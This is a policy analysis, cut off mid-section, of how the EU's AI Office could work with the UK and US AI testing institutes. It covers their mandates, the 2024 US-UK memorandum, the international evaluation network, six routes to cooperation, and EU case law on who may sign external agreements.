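# EU participation in AI safety testing partnerships with the United States and the United Kingdom

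## The testing institutes, their agreements and the EU's present place

In AI safety testing partnerships, governments pool their work on testing the most capable AI models. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two public testing bodies in November 2023 and signed an agreement to work together the following April. The European Union's own body is the AI Office, a department of the European Commission (the EU's executive). The AI Office meets the British and American institutes in a ten-member international network, but the EU is not a party to the UK-US agreement. Whether the EU could join that closer kind of cooperation, and on what terms, depends a good deal on the nature of the three bodies, which differ more than their shared membership of the network suggests.

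### What an evaluation is, and why governments want it early

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available or in development. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering medical questions and planning a journey. An evaluation is a structured test of what a frontier model can do, what harm it could cause, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training and filters that should make the model refuse dangerous requests. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes evaluations as central to the early institutes' work, with cyber, chemical and biological misuse as the typical subjects.

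To test whether a model could break into a company's network, for example, evaluators might build an imitation network on isolated computers, leave known weaknesses in it, give the model a goal and some ordinary hacking tools, and count how often it succeeds. The count means little by itself because it depends on how many attempts the model had, how well the instructions suited it and how much computing time the evaluators allowed. Drawing out a model's best performance, called elicitation, takes skill. Much of the scoring is automatic. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) defines an automated evaluation as one in which no human directly judges the individual answers. The scorer is often another language model.

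Comparing several models on the same test is often more useful than looking at any single score. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

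Pre-release testing is evaluation of a model by an outside body before its public release. The main argument for it is that a developer who learns of a weakness before launch can repair the safeguard, delay the release, or restrict who gets the model. After launch, people who would misuse the weakness can look for it too, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once copies are in circulation. If downloadable models trail closed ones by about half a year, as the hacking comparison suggests, testing an unreleased closed model can also give early warning of dangerous abilities that may soon appear in models anyone can run at home.

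UK AISI wrote to the British prime minister on 29 November 2026 that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed its uncertainty. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the passage as the prime minister read it to a parliamentary committee. According to techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, UK AISI intended its evaluations to give early warning of potential harm, not to label systems "safe" or "unsafe".

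### Two institutes and a regulator

UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of a government taskforce on AI models that began work in April 2023, and became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the AI safety summit the UK hosted at Bletchley Park. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025 and, according to the OECD, widened its mandate to cover AI-enabled cyber threats and hostile uses of AI as well as safety testing. It researches what advanced AI can do, and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks.

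UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that it relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. In 2024, TIME reported, Labour's technology spokesman Peter Kyle was promising a law that would make companies share their safety-test results with the government. Labour took office that summer, and more than two years later UK AISI still works by agreement.

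The American body has had three names in three years. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* interpreted the change as a move away from the word "safety" that left the institute's main job largely the same. The present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), dates from 2026 and fits President Trump's executive order renaming AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) covers the order's effects inside the space agency. Current American documents therefore use "SI" instead of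 "AI".

CAISSI's mandate is narrower than UK AISI's in testing but wider in its other duties. According to NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses the systems of America's adversaries, including for hidden backdoors, and represents the United States abroad, in part "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. The EU's AI Act is an obvious candidate for that description because it binds American developers that sell in Europe. European officials who propose closer cooperation with CAISSI are therefore dealing with a body instructed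 to resist the kind of law they enforce.

The first voluntary agreements, in 2024, were with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST announced that the institute would work closely with its British partner to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. These provide for evaluations before release, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. By then, CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's directives.

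In November 2026 the Associated Press found that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that some of its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News carried the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Guidance on methods still appears, and NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring "uplift", roughly how much a model helps someone attempting a task. A prospective partner can therefore get the centre's methods more easily than its findings.

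The AI Office is a different kind of institution, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and supports national authorities in their own tasks. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's binding law on AI systems and general-purpose models. The European Commission says the Office can evaluate models, demand information and measures from their providers, and impose sanctions. The Commission set up the Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, which OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) places some months before the Act entered into force.

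The AI Office has been able to use those powers since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), it can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to correct a problem or reduce a risk, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties because these models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to models of that class. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples that include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. UK AISI also works on most of these risks. The Commission's examples also include threats to fundamental rights, which are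 not among the risks that CAISI singles out.

The AI Office's work overlaps with that of UK AISI and CAISI, but its legal position is different. The two institutes test a model because its developer has agreed to let them, whereas the AI Office is a regulator and can require access. Before its powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quoted the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that access to models would, "where necessary", become mandatory from August 2026. Araujo and colleagues count the lack of regulatory powers among the defining traits of the British, American and Japanese institutes. They therefore class the AI Office as distinct, even though it has an AI safety unit, treats evaluation as a core activity and represents the EU when the institutes meet.

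A developer that falls out with UK AISI can legally stop sending it models, a weakness the AI Office does not share. But the AI Office can fine a developer that reveals a flaw to it, so any institute thinking of passing its findings to Brussels has to consider how the developers it works with would feel about that.

*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, mentions that a new White House task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This requirement does not extend to testing, which remains voluntary in the United States.

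### The US-UK memorandum of April 2024

The EU is not a party to the memorandum of understanding that US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and UK Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan signed on 1 April 2024. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of intended cooperation that normally creates no legal obligations. Nearly every line of the UK government's short official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), describes what the institutes "intend" to do.

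They intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including common methods, computing infrastructure and procedures, so that their work programmes would be "interoperable". They would carry out at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model. This promise was modest, probably deliberately, because two governments can test a model already on the market without negotiating over trade secrets. They would also collaborate on technical research and "explore" staff exchanges.

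The two institutes would also share information about all their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The contracts matter because both institutes receive unreleased models under agreements with developers, and the terms of those agreements limit what each institute may tell the other.

Both governments undertook to develop similar collaborations with other countries, so the memorandum was not meant to be exclusive. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* repeats this commitment. On the day of the signing, however, Donelan told TIME that the UK would not rush to legislate on AI, and said this was the area "where we do diverge from the E.U."

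The partnership took effect immediately and was active for at least its first months. According to the AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, by November 2024 the institutes had run several joint tests and were working together on a classification of risks. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the partnership still operates. Since the signing, both countries have changed governments and both institutes have new names and altered mandates. CAISI's official list of tasks does not include the British partnership.

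The clearest recent evidence of the partnership's limits came in September 2026. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Politico reported that month that the White House had asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. The Telegraph reported the reversal, and neither the companies nor the president's representatives had responded when Reuters relayed the news. The official summary of the memorandum does not promise either institute access to a developer's models, so the request broke no term that the two governments have made public. The episode showed that one institute can be left without new models to test even when the two share a method and have signed an agreement.

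### The Network

When signing the memorandum, Donelan predicted that the two countries would be the driving force in "what will become a network of institutes eventually". Less than two months later, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leaders from a group of governments, including the EU, agreed to link their testing bodies in such a network. The members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Before that meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged them to focus on work where cooperation would achieve more than the institutes could separately, such as agreeing on safety practices and deciding which kinds of information to share.

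The second of those has moved slowly, and the members have mainly produced common methods. At a meeting hosted by CAISI in San Diego in early December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a response to the pace of AI development. The new name also drops the word "safety", which the US had removed from its own institute's name six months earlier.

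In February 2026 the members published their shared view that evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, and state their uncertainty. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what to disclose and what to withhold among the open questions. By July 2026, when the members met again in Seoul, they had completed a first guide to best practice for third-party evaluators, which are bodies that test a developer's models but are independent of the developer.

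Washington and London describe this common work differently. The British government presents it as a matter of public trust in AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the American centre with founding the Network and lists the aims of US participation as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. These differences have evidently not prevented the members from agreeing on how to report a test.

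As of July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed ten members: the UK, the US, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. France, though part of the EU, is also a separate member with its own evaluation institute.

### Where the EU stands

The EU has been a member of the Network since its first meeting, and its AI Office had opened a technical dialogue with the US institute before then, in July 2024. A year later it took part in a joint test of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the EU among the participants in the exercise, which the UK, Singapore and Japan led. Any further EU role in transatlantic testing would therefore build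 on existing work.

The EU lacks the second layer, the closer agreements that several members of the Network have made in pairs. The US-UK memorandum is the oldest of these. The UK signed one with Australia in May 2026, and the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* announced that the two institutes will share insights on what new models can do and research emerging risks together. The UK's partnership with Canada dates from May 2024. The two governments renewed it in October 2026, two days after the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped its request to developers. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says they will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and look at coordinating evaluations. Canada and Australia, like the UK, test through institutes rather than through a body that enforces an AI law, so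 neither agreement shows how a regulator would fit into such a partnership.

The UK is at least nominally open to cooperation. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he was opening up UK AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries to help make frontier models safe, but he did not name any countries or set out terms (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

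## Choosing a form of participation

The EU could work more closely with the British and American institutes in five ways. It could ask to join the US-UK memorandum, make its own agreements with London and Washington, do more inside the Network, leave member states to sign their own agreements, or work through the G7, whose meetings it also attends. It could do several of these at once. The options differ in what they would provide (unreleased models, testing methods, results or staff), how many governments have to agree, and how soon work could start. The choice depends partly on how closely the bodies want to work together, since exchanging test methods requires a much simpler agreement than running a joint test.

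### How closely the AI Office and UK AISI could work

Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, sort the possible work of the AI Office and UK AISI into four levels of engagement:

- **Collaboration:** staff of both bodies work on a common problem together.
- **Coordination:** each body does its own work but adjusts it so that the two fit together and overlap less.
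- **Communication:** each body tells the other what it knows, without expecting the other to change course.
- **Separation:** each body works alone, because the matter is sensitive, priorities differ or resources are short.

For each of fifteen tasks, the brief has a suggestion at almost every level. For running evaluations, the two bodies could jointly test models already on the market (collaboration), agree on which of them examines which system (coordination), or share their testing tools (communication). They would separately run any test that needs sensitive information or privileged access to a model. For interpreting results, the most ambitious suggestion is mutual recognition, in which each side accepts the other's tests as meeting its own requirements. The least ambitious is for both teams to interpret the same results separately when a method is uncertain. This duplication could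 be worthwhile, because if two competent teams draw different conclusions from the same scores, the method probably needs more work.

Incident reporting offers a similar range of options. The bodies could build a common registry, align their definitions of an incident, or pass on reports as they receive them. Each would separately monitor the most sensitive cases, such as a cyberattack on an AI company.

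Of the options in the table, Thurnherr and colleagues favour collaboration on standards and international diplomacy, coordination on some aspects of evaluation, and communication on risk monitoring and incidents. They recommend collaboration when a problem is urgent or too big for one institution, and the work involves little sensitive information. Testing an unreleased frontier model is urgent and difficult but also highly sensitive, so their conditions conflict in the most important case. They are mostly cautious and reserve joint tests for released models. Yet they also call joint testing promising once the AI Office has its technical unit in place, and the precedents they cite are pre-release evaluations that UK AISI ran with partners in the United States, Japan and Singapore.

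The brief dates from March 2025, when UK AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had done no technical evaluations. The AI Office has since gained enforcement powers, which give it model access of its own that it can offer a partner. But these powers also give developers a stronger reason to want the two bodies kept separate.

A workable arrangement today might be for the EU and UK bodies to exchange methods and incident reports routinely, agree in advance who tests which model and when, and run joint tests on publicly available models. Each would make its own terms with developers for unreleased models. Exchanging methods needs no new agreement, since both bodies already do it in the Network. Dividing up the models needs regular meetings and a responsible official on each side, and joint tests need rules on costs, data and publication. Mutual recognition would need far more than any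 of these, because it would give a British test some legal effect inside the EU.

### What Britain has agreed with others

The UK's recent agreements show what it is willing to offer. On 12 November 2026 the British and Norwegian ministers responsible for AI signed a statement of intent in Oslo. In the statement, published by the Cabinet Office as *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they committed to "explore" several kinds of cooperation, from computing infrastructure to defence. Under one of these, UK AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, would share good practice in testing and exchange knowledge about the capabilities and risks of advanced systems, and the two countries' cyber security agencies would also be involved. The statement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law, and all cooperation depends on each side's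 laws, policies and available resources.

The UK does not reserve this sort of exchange for members of the Network, since Norway is not a member. The statement also involved little ceremony, with the two ministers signing two copies on the sidelines of a conference.

The renewed UK-Canada partnership of 13 October goes further. The Cabinet Office announced regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, exchanges on evaluation methods, and work on compatible security standards. Even after two years as partners, the two governments have agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They plan to share sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", which belong to the intelligence alliance of the UK, Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The EU is not a member, so it would need another secure route for the same material.

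The UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and France AI Research Institutes’ collaboration* describes a 2024 partnership with Inria, France's national institute for digital science, to advance AI safety research. Britain's agreement with Australia is also partly about research.

On the Oxford scale, the Norwegian statement counts as communication. The Canadian partnership counts as communication with some coordination, and its collaborative parts are still to be explored. The US-UK memorandum, which includes a promise of at least one joint test, is the only one of these agreements between governments that was clearly intended for collaborative testing. The Norwegian and Canadian texts and the public summary of the US-UK memorandum contain no promise that a partner will get access to an unreleased model. Developers control those models, so an agreement between institutes can only settle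 what the institutes do with their knowledge after a developer has given one of them access.

### Joining the US-UK agreement

Joining the memorandum would give the EU a single relationship with both countries, instead of two to negotiate separately. The memorandum is also, at least on paper, the most ambitious of the existing agreements, with common methods and procedures, joint tests and possible staff exchanges. Developers might benefit too if three public bodies agreed on one set of tests.

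The US and UK governments have given no sign that they want a third party in their agreement. They promised similar collaborations with other countries, which suggests parallel agreements more than adding countries to their own. Canada, Australia and Norway then each made a separate arrangement with the UK.

The UK and the US would both have to consent to the EU joining their agreement, and they would probably have to rewrite it. The agreement requires information sharing to respect contracts with developers. Two institutes that test models at developers' invitation can manage that condition, but it would be much harder to meet if one party were a regulator.

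US consent would be harder to get than British consent because CAISSI has been instructed to resist burdensome foreign regulation. But after UK AISI's access to new American models was interrupted in September, British officials may not want to risk irritating the US government by bringing in a European regulator.

One government could therefore block an application by refusing it, or the application could go unanswered for years. Even a successful application could deliver little if not much of the original partnership still operates. For now, this is the weakest of the five routes.

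### A separate agreement with the United Kingdom

An EU-UK agreement has a better chance because the two sides are already negotiating over technology. On 5 June 2026 the British business secretary, Peter Kyle, told a conference in Brussels that the EU and the UK should explore a technology partnership. Martuscelli's *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (2026) reports that his model was the Technology Prosperity Deal, which Britain signed with the United States in September 2025. The next EU-UK summit was due on 22 July. Vulcan Consulting's *The UK EU reset* (2026) reports that the two sides postponed it after Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister, and that it took place in Brussels on 20 November with his successor, Andy Burnham.

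The leaders' conclusions, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026, document 16174/26), include a plan for a "digital partnership". *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that the partnership could cover AI safety, digital wallets, quantum computing, trust services and secure connectivity, and that the leaders have yet to confirm its structure or function. *FAQ* (Edwicker, 2026), a summary for the campaign group Best for Britain, gives early 2027 as the intended launch date. It also describes a separate passage in which both sides promise to promote the safe and responsible development of AI ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

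The partnership could therefore cover AI safety, which might include model testing. Neither Shepherd nor Edwicker reports any commitment to test models jointly, exchange results or connect the AI Office with UK AISI.

Burnham and the EU's leaders back the planned digital partnership, but as of early December the two sides still have to write its text, decide how it will work and sign it. The House of Commons Library's *UK–EU summit agreements 2026* (2026) lists three agreements that the two sides concluded at the summit, on food and agricultural standards, emissions trading and a youth exchange scheme, but does not list the partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK/EU Summit 2026* (2026) includes the joint statement and explanatory notes on those three agreements, but no draft of the partnership. On 26 November the British government introduced a bill to put treaties with the EU into effect,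 including the food and emissions agreements.

The UK will keep following EU rules on food and emissions as they change. But the joint statement's passage on technology, which Shepherd quotes, promises cooperation "while safeguarding our regulatory autonomy". Leaders who insist on that autonomy may accept shared methods and even joint tests, but they are much less likely to accept mutual recognition, because it would let one side's test count under the other side's rules.

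The EU's existing digital partnerships suggest how the UK partnership may work. Each has a council of ministers and commissioners that meets periodically. The Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025) records that Canada's AI minister and Commissioner Virkkunen co-chaired a meeting in Montréal on 8 December 2025. The two sides signed one agreement on AI and another on digital credentials there, according to MLex's *AI, digital identity systems cooperation agreed under EU-Canada partnership* (2025). The equivalent council with Japan held its fourth meeting in May 2026, according to the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting of the European Union* (2026). If the UK partnership follows this pattern, its launch would mainly create a forum where ministers could later sign an agreement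 on testing.

A lighter option is an administrative arrangement between the AI Office and UK AISI, which could be set up without waiting for the digital partnership. The Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, to which the AI Office belongs, signed a similar arrangement with Ofcom, the British communications regulator, in May 2024. Niestadt (2026), in *EU-UK digital cooperation*, a note for the European Parliament's research service, describes plans for joint training, expert dialogues and studies to help both sides enforce their online safety laws. However, UK AISI depends on companies' goodwill and could lose some of it by talking to a regulator. Ofcom and the Commission do not run this risk with each other because both already enforce laws against companies.

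According to Niestadt, EU-UK digital cooperation still consists mainly of dialogue, information exchange and joint work in international bodies, and the joint statement from the 2025 summit did not explicitly mention digital policy. The 2026 plan goes further. An agreement under it could realistically provide for sharing methods and general findings about risks, and perhaps for staff secondments. UK AISI could share detailed results only where its contracts with developers allow it.

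The risk is that the partnership launches with a line about AI safety but nothing that obliges anybody to act on it. The EU-UK text could reduce this risk by following the Norwegian statement, which names the two bodies that should cooperate and the topics they should cooperate on. If the text named the AI Office and UK AISI in the same way, officials on both sides would at least have a mandate to organise the work. Politics could still delay it, as one prime minister's resignation has already postponed the summit by four months.

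### A separate agreement with the United States

The EU and the United States have less existing cooperation to build on. The AI Office and the US institute opened their technical dialogue in July 2024, under the Biden administration, and it has not led to an agreement like the one between the US and the UK. Thurnherr and colleagues were already noting heightened tension between the two over technology regulation by the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

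The AI Office can study CAISI's published guidance on methods and comment on its drafts without any agreement. An agreement would be most useful for getting access to the centre's unpublished results, but the US government seems least willing to share those.

An EU-US agreement would need the consent of the Commerce Department and very probably the White House. Staff could resume a dialogue within weeks because they already know one another from the Network, but a signed agreement looks unlikely while the two governments disagree about the AI Act. Even if they signed one, it might not survive the first large fine on an American developer. For now, a modest dialogue about test design would be more durable than a broad agreement, and its collapse would do less damage.

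### Deeper work inside the Network

More ambitious work in the Network is the quickest way to start because it requires no new membership. The 2025 test of AI agents showed that a few members can organise an exercise and invite others to join. The AI Office could propose an exercise, or offer to pay for the computing time or translation that a larger one needs.

The Network is strongest on testing methods. Its members can agree on how to report uncertainty, or run the same test on the same public model and learn from the differences in their scores. All participants can see the results of such exercises, so the results seldom include anything a developer would consider confidential. Two members will probably agree on how to share confidential findings before all ten do.

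The Network's broad membership is also an advantage. Because the United States is a member, American and European evaluators keep meeting even when their governments are at odds. The UK coordinates the Network, so the AI Office also deals regularly with UK AISI through it.

Failure would probably be undramatic. The members could keep publishing sound guidance that every government can sign, while the sensitive work moves into bilateral agreements to which the EU is not a party.

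### Agreements by individual member states

France already works with the UK in this way, and other member states could follow. A national institute is attractive to a British or American partner because it does not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. A developer might let a French evaluator see UK AISI's findings but object to the Commission seeing them.

A bilateral agreement would require only two governments to agree, and the Norwegian example suggests that they could do so quickly. Norway is outside the EU, but a member state's digital minister might sign a similar statement. The benefits could include shared research and methods, and staff exchanges would be easier to arrange between two national institutes than among ten.

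The benefits of a national agreement are hard to extend to the EU as a whole. If France passed British findings on to the AI Office, developers would worry as much as if the AI Office had received them directly, and UK AISI might start to share less with France. If France kept the findings to itself, it would know more about a model than the body responsible for supervising it. Sharing test methods does not raise this problem, because a better way of testing a model for hacking skill reveals no company's secrets. National agreements are therefore more useful to the EU for research and training than for obtaining test results.

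Partnerships with individual member states could also leave some European countries out. France is the only member state with its own seat in the Network, and a small country without a testing institute has little to offer in exchange. A government that prefers to deal with member states separately could then cite these partnerships as a reason to avoid an agreement with the EU.

### Cooperation through the G7

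The EU takes part in the G7 alongside the United States, the UK, Canada, Japan and three of its own members (France, Germany and Italy). Thurnherr and colleagues cite as a precedent the Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, to which both the EU and the UK contributed. G7 leaders could endorse common principles for pre-release testing, or ask their institutes to agree on a shared format for reporting dangerous capabilities. A request from the leaders would carry more political weight than one from the institutes themselves.

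The G7 has no testing laboratory and no models to examine. It could give the institutes a mandate, but they would still have to do the work through the Network or under bilateral agreements.

All G7 members have to agree on a text, which may be difficult because the United States and the UK both declined to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit. The United States will also hold the G7 presidency in 2027, so it will have the most influence over whether testing appears on the agenda. The most likely failure is a paragraph general enough for everyone to accept, with no institute responsible for carrying it out.

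Smaller groups may be able to act faster. The Cabinet Office notes that Canada's AI minister convened like-minded ministers on 18 September 2026 to strengthen cooperation on AI safety. Such a meeting has less authority than a G7 summit, but ministers can hold it without US permission.

### The forms compared

The EU's best opportunity is the digital partnership with the UK, because the text has not been written yet and the two leaderships have already named AI safety as a possible subject. While that negotiation continues, the AI Office can propose joint tests in the Network and build a record as a competent partner. Neither effort should wait for the United States. An EU-UK arrangement on methods and released models does not need American consent, although the United States could still put pressure on any work involving unreleased American models.

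| Form | What it could deliver | Who must consent | How soon it could start | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the US-UK agreement | Common methods, joint tests, possibly staff exchanges | The US, the UK and the EU | No process exists; probably years | Washington refuses or does not reply |
| Separate agreement with the UK | Methods, general findings, possibly staff; detailed results only where developers' contracts allow | The UK and the EU | Digital partnership planned for early 2027; testing terms could come later | A line on AI safety that nobody acts on |
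| Separate agreement with the US | Dialogue on test design; results in principle | The EU, the Commerce Department and probably the White House | Dialogue within weeks; an agreement is unlikely soon | A dispute over enforcement of the AI Act |
| Deeper work in the Network | Methods and results of joint exercises, mostly on public models | The members that take part in each exercise | At once | Sensitive work moves to bilateral agreements without the EU |
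| Agreements by member states | Research, methods, staff exchanges | The two governments concerned | Months | Findings stay in one capital, or partners share less |
| Cooperation through the G7 | Common principles and a political mandate | All G7 members and the EU | The next summit, under a US presidency in 2027 | A vague text with no institute responsible |

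## Who can sign and who can test for the EU

A British minister can sign a statement on AI testing on the sidelines of a conference, as one did with Norway in November 2026. The European Commission has less freedom. It represents the EU abroad on most subjects, but the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states meet, makes the policy. The EU's Court of Justice has twice overturned Commission decisions to make an agreement with another country without the Council's approval. Even if an agreement were properly signed, the EU would need people who can run the tests it had promised, and it has few of them.

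### Binding agreements and non-binding arrangements

A binding international agreement creates obligations that the other side can hold the EU to under international law. Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out how the EU makes one. The Commission recommends talks, the Council authorises them and may attach instructions, and the Commission negotiates. The Council then decides whether to sign the text and, later, whether to conclude it. Only conclusion commits the EU to the agreement. The European Parliament must consent before the Council concludes an agreement in a field where Parliament and the Council make laws jointly. The AI Act belongs to such a field, so a binding agreement on testing under the Act would probably need Parliament's consent.

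Most testing partnerships don't need a binding agreement, because two institutes can exchange test methods or run the same test on a public model without changing anyone's legal rights. Mutual recognition would need one. For a British test to count as a European one, a developer has to be able to rely on it when the AI Office challenges the result, and a statement of intentions can't offer that protection.

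The alternative is a non-binding arrangement. Officials may call it a memorandum of understanding, a joint statement or an administrative arrangement, but the label has no legal significance. In the Court of Justice's *Council v Commission* (2016), the Council and the Commission both accepted that Article 218 does not apply to non-binding texts, and the Council pointed out that the Treaty has no specific procedure for them. The rules on who may sign them therefore come mainly from court rulings.

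### The competition agreement of 1991

On 23 September 1991 Sir Leon Brittan, a vice-president of the Commission, signed a competition agreement in Washington with the US Attorney General and the head of the Federal Trade Commission. The competition authorities on both sides were to notify each other of cases that affected the other's interests, exchange information, coordinate enforcement and consult. Either side could withhold information that its own law protected and could leave at 60 days' notice. A memorandum on AI safety testing could reuse much of this agreement.

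France sued, with support from Spain and the Netherlands. The Commission replied that the agreement was only administrative, so if the Commission failed to do its part, the Americans could end the agreement but could not bring a claim against the European Community, the EU's forerunner. The Court of Justice disagreed in *France v Commission* (1994), case C-327/91. It found from the wording that the parties had meant to produce legal effects, and that the Community could be liable if the Commission did not perform. It held that only the Council could conclude such an agreement.

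The Commission also argued that because it enforced competition law inside the Community, it must be able to make agreements about that law with others. Of its arguments, this is the closest to the AI Office's position. The Court rejected it because a power to take decisions under internal rules does not change who concludes treaties. The AI Office's powers to demand access to a model and to fine its provider are also internal, so they give the Commission no authority to bind the EU to an agreement with a foreign testing institute.

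### The regulatory guidelines of 2002

The Commission chose its wording more carefully the next time. Between 1999 and 2002, Commission and US officials drew up guidelines on how the two sides would consult each other when preparing technical rules for goods. Nobody signed the guidelines, which regulators on both sides only "intend to apply" voluntarily, and the Commission pointed out that they had no clauses on entry into force, termination or disputes.

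France sued again, arguing that a text this detailed and operational was binding regardless of what the negotiators had told each other. The Court of Justice ruled against France in *France v Commission* (2004), case C-233/02. It held that the parties' intention decides whether a text is binding, and that the voluntary wording showed they did not intend to be bound.

The Commission's win was narrow. France had claimed only that the guidelines were binding, so the Court did not have to decide who may adopt non-binding ones. The judges nevertheless warned that the Commission cannot adopt a measure merely because it is non-binding, and that the division of powers between the institutions still applies. They also noted that the Council had approved the wider programme from which the guidelines came, and that the Commission had kept the Council's trade committee informed throughout.

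### The Swiss memorandum

The question left open in 2004 arose again in a dispute over a Swiss financial contribution. Switzerland is outside the EU but has wide access to its market, and in 2006 it agreed to contribute funds for newer member states. The Swiss could not accept a binding agreement, so the two sides wrote a memorandum of understanding. When Croatia was about to join the EU, the Council asked the Commission to discuss a further contribution, and the two sides settled on 45 million Swiss francs. Two members of the Commission signed an addendum to the memorandum on 7 November 2013, although the Council and member states had already protested that the Council had not approved the signature.

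The Council and the Commission agreed that the addendum was non-binding. The Commission argued that it was only presenting to the Swiss a position the Council had already taken. The Court rejected this argument in case C-660/13, and its reasoning applies to any agreement with another country, binding or not. Deciding whether to sign requires weighing the EU's interests in its relations with that country. This is policy-making, which the Treaty assigns to the Council. The Council cannot do it fully in advance because nobody knows the final text when talks begin, so it must approve the text before signature even if the text matches its instructions exactly.

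The Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision but kept its effects in place until a new decision replaced it, to avoid harming relations with Switzerland. A foreign partner would therefore not necessarily lose an agreement because of a dispute between EU institutions. The United Kingdom, then a member state, intervened in support of the Council, arguing that the Council's approval was required. British officials negotiating a testing memorandum with the EU would now have to wait for that approval.

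The Council's lawyers interpreted the judgment broadly. In *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016), a Council note to the member states' ambassadors, they concluded that the Commission needs explicit authorisation to open talks with a particular country and again to sign the result. They applied this to every non-binding text whose content involves the Union, even if the named party is a single institution or department.

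That is the winning side's interpretation, and its last part is debatable. The judges ruled on an agreement "such as the agreement at issue", and they stressed that the amount and duration of the Swiss contribution were essential parts of EU policy. A plan to compare two ways of scoring a hacking test is a smaller matter. The institutions have since tried to avoid another lawsuit. According to the Council's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017), its secretariat, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service agreed on administrative procedures for getting non-binding texts to the Council in time.

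### Applying the judgments to a testing memorandum

The AI Office and UK AISI might, for example, want a three-page text under which they would exchange test methods, run two joint exercises a year on released models, warn each other about dangerous capabilities and lend each other staff.

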